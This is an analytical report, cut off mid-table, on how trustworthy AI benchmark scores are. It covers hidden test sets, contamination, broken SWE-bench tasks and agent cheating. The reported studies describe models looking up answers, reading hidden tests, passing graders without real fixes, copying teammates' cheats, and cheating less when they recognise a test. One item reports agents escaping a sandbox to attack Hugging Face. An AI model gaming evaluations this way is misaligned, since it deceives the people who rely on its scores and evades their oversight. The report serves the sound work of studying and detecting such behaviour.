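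ARC Prize uses the gap between these two scores to check submissions from outside teams. It accepts a new score only if the gap is within a set range:

| Benchmark | Largest accepted gap | Score expected to be higher |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | ±10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ±3 points | Neither |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ±15 points | Semi-private |

A public score far above the semi-private one suggests that a team has tuned its system to the public tasks. But the ±3-point range for ARC-AGI-2 is narrow for a test of 120 semi-private tasks. If those tasks were a random draw, the score of a system with a true success rate of 74% would have a standard error of 4 points, and it would fall outside the range nearly half the time by chance. Matching the two sets for difficulty should reduce this problem, but probably not remove it. Land's gap of 3.2 points would fall just outside the range, although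 ARC Prize verified the score in February 2026.

It is also unclear whether ARC-AGI-3's public games are easier or harder than its hidden ones. The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while the current policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness, which fits the earlier description better.

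### When the gap narrows

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. Suppose the leading models score 70% on the public tasks and 60% on the semi-private ones, and a year later their successors score 80% and 79%. Companies could always train on the public tasks, so the faster rise on the semi-private ones may mean that those tasks have leaked.

The gap could also have narrowed without a leak. Newer models may have improved most at whatever made the semi-private tasks harder. Luck can move a score on 120 tasks by several points, and the gap has to shrink as both scores approach 100%. If the semi-private tasks are the easier ones, as ARC Prize now expects for ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap at first.

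A small gap therefore counts in favour of an outside team's entry, but a shrinking gap is a warning that the semi-private tasks may have leaked. A system trained on both the public tasks and leaked semi-private ones could easily pass the check on outside entries. Comparing semi-private scores with private ones would be a better test for leaks, but running commercial models on the private tasks would expose those tasks too.

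Hidden tasks can also lose their novelty without leaking. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training. They can't tell whether Google intended this or how much it raised the score.

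A company could also have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. With millions of such puzzles, a hidden task may closely resemble one the model has already solved. In response, ARC Prize made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones and published far fewer examples. Even so, a hidden set is of little use for ranking once models solve nearly all of it, as GPT-6 Astra did using OpenAI's memory features.

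### Keeping developers guessing

Secrecy may also change what developers choose to improve. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model an operator who has tests for only some of the abilities that matter to society. If the operator announces a fixed list of tests, a developer has no reason to work on anything else, but if the tests are drawn at random and kept secret, the developer has to prepare for everything that might come up.

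Suppose coding, maths and Swahili matter equally, and a developer has 12 units of effort to divide among them. Performance in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The benchmark operator has no Swahili test.

| What the developer expects | Coding | Maths | Swahili | Total performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of coding and maths only | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Any of the three, equally likely | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.0 |

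Secrecy improves the model's Swahili because the developer overestimates what the operator can test. The main theorem limits how far the resulting model can fall short of the best possible one for society:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task. D measures how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from what society needs, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The shortfall can never exceed B, so the guarantee is informative only when D is below 0.25. Even when the test is hidden, a developer who expects it to be narrow will build a narrow model.

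Rankings become noisier because the theorem applies to a test with a single random task. Using k tasks reduces the typical error of a score to about σ/√k, where σ is the spread of a model's scores across tasks. But the developer learns which tasks appeared after each round, and more tasks give away more about what the operator is able to test. After t rounds with N possible tasks, the paper's limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to kt / (kt + N). With a spread of 40 points, 400 possible tasks and ten rounds, the trade-off looks like this:

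| Tasks per round | Typical error of a score | kt / (kt + N) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 points | 0.09 |
| 16 | 10 points | 0.29 |
| 64 | 5 points | 0.62 |

Giving every model the same tasks in a round would cancel some of the noise in comparisons, but an error of 20 points would still make most leaderboards useless.

Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that operators keep looking for abilities their tests miss, for example through reports of failures in real use, and add tests for them. They simulated 200 rounds with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model drifted steadily further from what society needed unless operators added new kinds of test, which eventually reversed the drift. Results were worst when operators revealed many tasks each round and updated the test slowly, which the researchers say is common practice.

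Real operators may struggle to keep up, since HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. The simulation also specifies what developers believe, which nobody can easily measure in practice. And the argument depends on developers being unsure which abilities the test will cover. ARC-AGI-2 hides its puzzles but publishes their format, so developers still know to practise grid puzzles.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

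Outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes, so an error in the answer key may go unnoticed for years. Researchers also can't examine which questions a model failed. Outsiders have to trust the operator to treat all submitters equally, since any submitter with privileged access to the test has an unfair advantage. This concern arose over OpenAI and the maths benchmark FrontierMath.

Publishing everything about a benchmark makes errors easier to find but lets test questions get into training data, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which operators hide a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and exact scoring rules) but publish its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so).

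The American SAT is one precedent for hidden test sets. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI benchmarks need stronger protection because a student can remember only a few questions, while testing a model through an API sends its provider every question in full.

The proposal goes too far in hiding scoring rules. For example, submitters need to know whether a wrong answer loses points so they can decide when a model should abstain. An operator can publish that rule without revealing any questions.

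ARC Prize follows much of this approach. It publishes its testing code, its methods and models' answers to public tasks. Three outside academics review its policy, but they don't review every result, so outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize's handling of the hidden tasks. An operator could let independent reviewers inspect a random sample of hidden tasks and the answers to them. It could also publish old tasks after replacing them, which would reveal past mistakes without giving away the current test.

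The US National Institute of Standards and Technology can keep its face recognition test images secret because companies submit their algorithms and the institute runs them itself. Kaggle's offline contests offer similar protection. AI companies are unlikely to hand over their most valuable models for testing on a benchmark operator's machines, so most hidden tests of those models will still depend partly on the companies' promises not to keep the questions.

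## Submissions that contain or fetch the answers

Hiding a test set gives no protection if an agent can find the answers during the run or the submitter has already put them in the agent. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are public and whose agents may use the internet, has had both problems. Its operators define cheating as a submitter altering the benchmark in its agent's favour or giving the agent information about particular tasks. Building a better general-purpose harness doesn't count as cheating. In reward hacking, the model itself takes the shortcut, usually by finding the solution online.

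A submitter has little reason to look for reward hacking when it raises the score. Suppose a model passes 180 of 330 trials on its own and another 20 by looking up the answers. It scores 60.6% instead of 54.5%, and the submitter may not know why. Reading hundreds of long trajectories takes time, and finding the 20 bad trials would only lower the submitter's score, while rivals who hadn't checked would keep their inflated scores. A company that picks the best-scoring version of a model may also unintentionally pick the one that hacks most.

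### Four cases on Terminal-Bench

The start-up OpenBlock Labs was responsible for two of the known cases. In September 2025 it submitted a score for its agent, OB-1, that would have taken first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that OpenBlock had allowed 30 minutes for every task, though most had a limit of five. This gave OB-1 more time on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that changing the limits was cheating, and the operators accepted that it had acted in good faith. OpenBlock then reran the test with the correct limits and still came first.

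The other OpenBlock case was much more serious. OB-1 was again in first place, this time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, when a rival developer examined its software on 13 March 2026. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, reported that key parts of the product later disappeared but an archived copy survived. Terminal-Bench's operators concluded that OB-1's program contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. They removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. Unlike the time limits, encrypted answers are hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

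QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test files as part of its setup. These files show what a solution has to do to pass. QuantFlow said it had included them by accident when it adapted its own automated-testing code for the submission. The operators removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a guidance file. In several trials, it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The operators set those trials' scores to zero and let the rest of the entry stand, so they treated this as reward hacking. However, the harness contributed by having the agent prepare guidance first. The operators' notice includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

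### The new rules

After these cases, the operators began requiring trajectories for all passing trials and using an AI judge to check them for reward hacking. A hacked trial scores zero. If the submitter has cheated, the operators remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may enter again. Submitters can challenge a finding, and the operators promised to publish the judge so that submitters could check their entries before submitting them.

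The judge does the checking that submitters have little reason to do, but it will make mistakes. Suppose a submission has 200 passing trials, of which 10 are hacked, and the judge catches 80% of the hacked trials and wrongly flags 4% of the honest ones. It would flag eight hacked trials and about eight honest ones. The submitter can get the honest trials restored on appeal, but has no reason to mention the two hacked trials the judge missed. Publishing the judge makes the process fairer, but it also lets a dishonest submitter adjust an agent until the judge no longer flags its trials.

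Evidence of how the rules have worked is limited. In July 2026 an anonymous commenter, GodelNumbering, praised the operators for removing many dubious entries from the version 2.0 leaderboard, but complained that AI labs still published results with altered time limits or hardware, and questioned the time allowed in an official GPT-5.5 entry. One comment is weak evidence against any particular entry, but it does show a gap in the rules, because operators can remove a result from their leaderboard but can't stop a company from publishing it in a launch announcement.

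Some of the official limits were also wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*, these included time or hardware limits too tight for valid solutions to finish. Version 2.1 fixed the defects, which raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. A submitter who extends a limit may be correcting a real fault, but the comparison is fair only if every submitter gets the same correction.

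Penalties also leave the loopholes in place. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks. Leading models given only the task description could pass 323 of the tasks (16%) by exploiting a loophole. Even the separate grading environment in Terminal-Bench 4.0 can't correct a badly designed test.

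### Fixes left in the project's history

The coding benchmark SWE-bench gives an agent the code of an open-source project as it was before a real bug was fixed, and the agent has to fix the bug. In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, warned of "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark, according to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025). The agents' copies of the projects included a record of later changes, which could contain the fix.

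SWE-bench's maintainers later removed this record, but not everyone who ran the test had the corrected copies. The same weakness affected SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended as a replacement.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 trajectories from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful ones, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the project's history.

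Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with other models and also hid answer files and revealing task labels.

| Model | Tested by | Usual setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Cursor | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Zheng and colleagues | 78.8% | 57.3% |
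| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 50.0% | 49.1% |

GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 29 points to 8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had reported that the model learned during training to read protected files and look for hidden tests. Z.ai had tried to train this behaviour out, but evidently did not fully succeed.

In the audit, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points in the sealed test, when Cursor closed the loopholes. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. The 14-point fall is therefore a much better estimate of the inflation than the 63%, though it may be slightly too high, because an agent without the internet also loses legitimate help such as documentation.

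Loopholes can also exaggerate progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the usual setup and by 6.0 in the sealed one. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth to last among the 18 model settings the company listed. Companies do sometimes look for reward hacking, then, even when the results make their own products look worse. But Cursor also had a commercial reason to question the benchmark, since it runs a rival one based on private code.

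### The US government's review

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched records of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman published the results in December 2025. They use "cheating" to describe models' behaviour, so the term covers Terminal-Bench's reward hacking. They distinguish finding information that gives away the solution from satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended work.

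NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three AI models read each transcript for the review. The models had a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark and information about the intended solution, which made them more reliable. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the review counted cases with an average score of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

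| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Finding newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Causing the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

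These are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages, and the rates differed between models. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, all five cases of satisfying the SWE-bench tests without a real fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose own rate was therefore 1%. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, so the tasks themselves were much of the problem.

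Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In a Cybench task, an agent has to break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a secret string called a flag. All 14 models in one part of the review tried to guess a flag at least once, but none succeeded, so guessing didn't affect their scores. It might have on a benchmark with shorter answers.

### Twenty-two models on 23 security tasks

The security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on the same benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model tried every task under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer, and the severe version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

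An AI judge read all 1,518 trajectories, and a program searched them for suspicious actions. Where the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers added these later steps after finding that the judge missed evidence in trajectories of more than 100 messages, and the average trajectory had about 111. They also discarded one model's run under the standard instructions because the model had mostly quit without trying.

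| Instructions | Passed | Passed without cheating | Tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

In the baseline, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried it at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating and say it inflated some scores up to fivefold.

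That overstates the inflation, because a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the baseline, eight of them without cheating, and 20 under the standard instructions, all without cheating. The fivefold figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed two tasks without cheating in the baseline and nine under the standard instructions. Across all the models, the share of tasks passed without cheating rose to about 35% when the instructions forbade cheating, so the baseline score was probably about 6 or 7 points too high, not 15.

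Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, and the researchers estimate that chance could change a model's result by about four tasks. The averages are therefore more reliable than the figures for single models.

Warnings were easy to add and worked well, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe instructions. Web searches for answers fell from 161 tasks to 25. Attempts to find answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20, including attempts by seven models that hadn't tried this in the baseline. In seven cases a model referred to the rule and then broke it. An operator who wants to prevent cheating therefore also has to remove the answers or block access to them.

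AI companies seldom report checking their security scores for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at reports from seven developers. Four evaluated their models' security skills, and none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated trials from Opus 4.7's software-engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its security scores.

### Why the estimates differ so much

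Estimates of cheating on Cybench range from CAISI's 0.3% to Dreadnode's 37.1%, partly because the two percentages measure different things. CAISI's figure is the share of all runs that succeeded by cheating, while Dreadnode's is the share of successful runs that involved cheating. Calculated CAISI's way, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4%. The Meerkat audit, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

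That still leaves a fiftyfold difference between CAISI and Dreadnode, for which there are several likely reasons:

- **Tools.** Dreadnode gave its agents a web search tool. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only by writing commands or code.
- **Models.** CAISI's records ended with models from 2025, such as GPT-5. Cursor's results also suggest that some newer models look up answers more often, though it saw no such rise among OpenAI's.
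- **Definitions.** Dreadnode counted a search for a task's published solution as cheating even if the search found nothing useful. A model that searched in vain and then solved the task itself would count as a cheated pass.
- **Detection.** Dreadnode's program caught signs of cheating that its AI judge had missed. CAISI relied on AI reviewers to find suspicious runs, with people checking the successful cases they found.

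The researchers didn't vary these one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. But the type of task alone can make a large difference. Kouremetis and colleagues cite tests by the evaluator METR in which leading models hacked 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and more than 30% of runs on research-engineering tasks.

Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A harness that runs many agents with shared notes could therefore produce far more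 reward hacking than the same model working alone, and an operator who rejects a cheat should also remove it from those notes.

Whether a search counts as cheating is disputable when no rule forbids it. NIST's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the model should have known it was cheating. This definition is right for judging a score, because a looked-up answer is poor evidence of hacking skill even if the model found it innocently, but it is less suitable for judging the model. Dreadnode's 33.0% comes from agents with a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions, so the 8.5% under severe instructions is better evidence of willingness to break rules.

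The UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it checked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026). Asking whether a model ever cheats is no longer very useful, because most models probably will if given enough runs and an open internet connection.

### Lower rates in the newest models

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat much less. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that tempt an agent to take a forbidden or harmful shortcut. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

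| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, but smaller differences may be. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

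The test covers more than looking up answers. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. A low rate is therefore encouraging, but an operator can't infer from it how often the same model would search for a published solution to a benchmark task. Such behaviour can also do harm outside a benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data.

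Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added to the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

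The same researcher gave Fable 5.2 a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws and a target that was hard to reach. The model exploited the flaws, partly by doing an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. On peralice's own cheating benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for both. The measured rate depends heavily on the tasks, even among the newest models.

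If a model cheats less when it recognises a benchmark, its leaderboard score will better reflect its ability, but customers may see more cheating than occurred in testing. Recognition can also make a model cheat more. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the test machine had newer software. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

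## Coding scores and useful work

Software benchmarks offer the fullest evidence about whether scores track usefulness, because programmers can read a model's code and decide whether they would use it. Even without cheating, a model can write a change that passes every test but that the program's owners would reject.

### What a SWE-bench task tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of an open-source project report a bug there, someone proposes a fix, and the project's maintainers review it and merge it into the project if they approve. For each task, the model is given the bug report and the project's repository (its full collection of code) from before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

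One task asks the model to fix a function in SymPy, an algebra program. The function solves xⁿ = a (mod p) but misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. To grade the model's patch, the benchmark's software runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passes and should still pass with the patch, to show that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

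Passing the tests is weak evidence that code is readable. A model could fix the SymPy bug by copying the whole function and adding a line to the copy. The tests might pass, but the maintainers would have to keep both copies up to date. A passing patch can also rewrite unrelated files, cause a problem that no test covers, or ignore the project's conventions. SWE-bench gives developers no reason to train a model to avoid any of this.

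### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and in August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5–10% of these were faulty. The benchmark became a standard part of model launches. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model.

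By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
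|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a detail that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The SymPy task has the second fault. The programmer who fixed the bug fixed two others at the same time, and the tests check all three, but the model reads only one of the bug reports. In a task with the first fault, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails.

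The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The full share is at least that high, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

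A model can still pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes word for word. Gemini could do this from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed some, so a second model checked for this and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

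This is convincing evidence that all three models were trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorised. If memorisation explained all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes, it would have added 6.2 points to its score. Unfair tests lower scores and memorisation raises them, so the benchmark may have understated some models' ability and overstated others'.

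OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Despite its earlier estimate, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs, which runs Pro, designed it with harder tasks from more varied software. To reduce contamination, it chose public code under licences such as the GPL, which restrict how companies can reuse the code, and added private code from start-ups. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

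OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a period that began before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

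Some of the faults made tasks too easy. If a task asks for a calendar that works in every time zone but the tests try only one, an incomplete fix will pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The score of 80.3% is a sign that models were getting credit on broken tasks. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved all the others would score between 66% and 73%. At least 8 to 14 points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. Some of that credit may have been deserved, since a model can work out a missing detail by studying the project. But an incomplete fix, a remembered answer or one retrieved during the run would have earned the same credit. *AgentSeal* reports that the tests for 148 tasks are visible on the public pages where programmers proposed the original fixes, though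 this doesn't prove that any model used them.

Scale Labs had a fair criticism of earlier benchmarks, which left out the vague bug reports that real programmers have to deal with. But a real programmer can ask what a report means. In SWE-bench Pro, the model has to guess, and the hidden tests accept only some of the reasonable guesses. To reward good handling of vague requests, a benchmark could let the model ask questions.

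### What developers report now

Launch announcements now feature newer tests. OpenAI featured Terminal-Bench 4.0 when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In November, Anthropic reported FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 results for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
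| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |

On FrontierCode, Fable ran at its "Xhigh" reasoning setting and Carbon at "Medium", so the 8-point gap between them may be partly due to the difference in settings.

FrontierCode tries to measure much of what SWE-bench leaves out. Its operator, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also set the criteria for whether a patch is good enough to merge, including style, test quality and staying within the scope of the request. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the points it earns.

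This scoring gives developers a reason to train models to write code that other people can maintain. OpenAI's instruction to Astra to avoid needless files is an early sign of that. Cognition also reports that FrontierCode accepts bad patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. But Cognition measured this itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

Version 2.0 has larger tasks, whose model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares scores on the two versions:

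| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, while the other five stayed in the same order. Developers may have tuned some models to the older version, or larger tasks may reveal differences that don't show up on smaller ones. The scores fit either explanation. In both cases, a buyer who saw only version 1.1 would have underestimated how much the six models differ on larger jobs.

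Companies also report scores on benchmarks that outsiders cannot examine. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without describing how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Cursor led its Composer 2.5 announcement with the model's scores on its own CursorBench. A private benchmark is harder for rivals to train on, but its owner can choose tasks that suit its own product.

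### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR (2026) compared automatic grading with the judgement of four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 bugs. For each patch, they said whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and why.

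METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Reviewers evidently differ, or have become stricter over time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After adjusting for how strictly maintainers judged human work, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their SWE-bench scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't really fix the bug.

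The adjustment is imprecise because it rests on 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. But even the lowest plausible figure for human patches, about 55%, would leave a substantial gap.

METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long its tasks take.

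METR helped the models by removing debugging files they had left behind and telling the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests. But the models were at a disadvantage in having only one try, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

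The bugs were also small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier study by METR (2025) of 18 issues from two other projects. The newest model in the 2026 study is more than a year old, so the size of the gap may be quite different for Fable 5.2 or Astra, particularly if their developers trained them with benchmarks like FrontierCode in mind.

### Does practice for SWE-bench help with other programming?

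Training a model to fix SWE-bench bugs might also make it better at programming in general. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven open models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing bugs. They compared each one with the model it had started from, so any difference came from the extra training.

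The researchers, most of whom work for the software company JetBrains, wrote three new tests based on Django. Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so skills learned for that benchmark should have been especially useful there. In these tests, the models had to write a missing piece of code, complete a half-written piece, or find and repair a damaged one. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consisted of self-contained programming problems.

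| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 |
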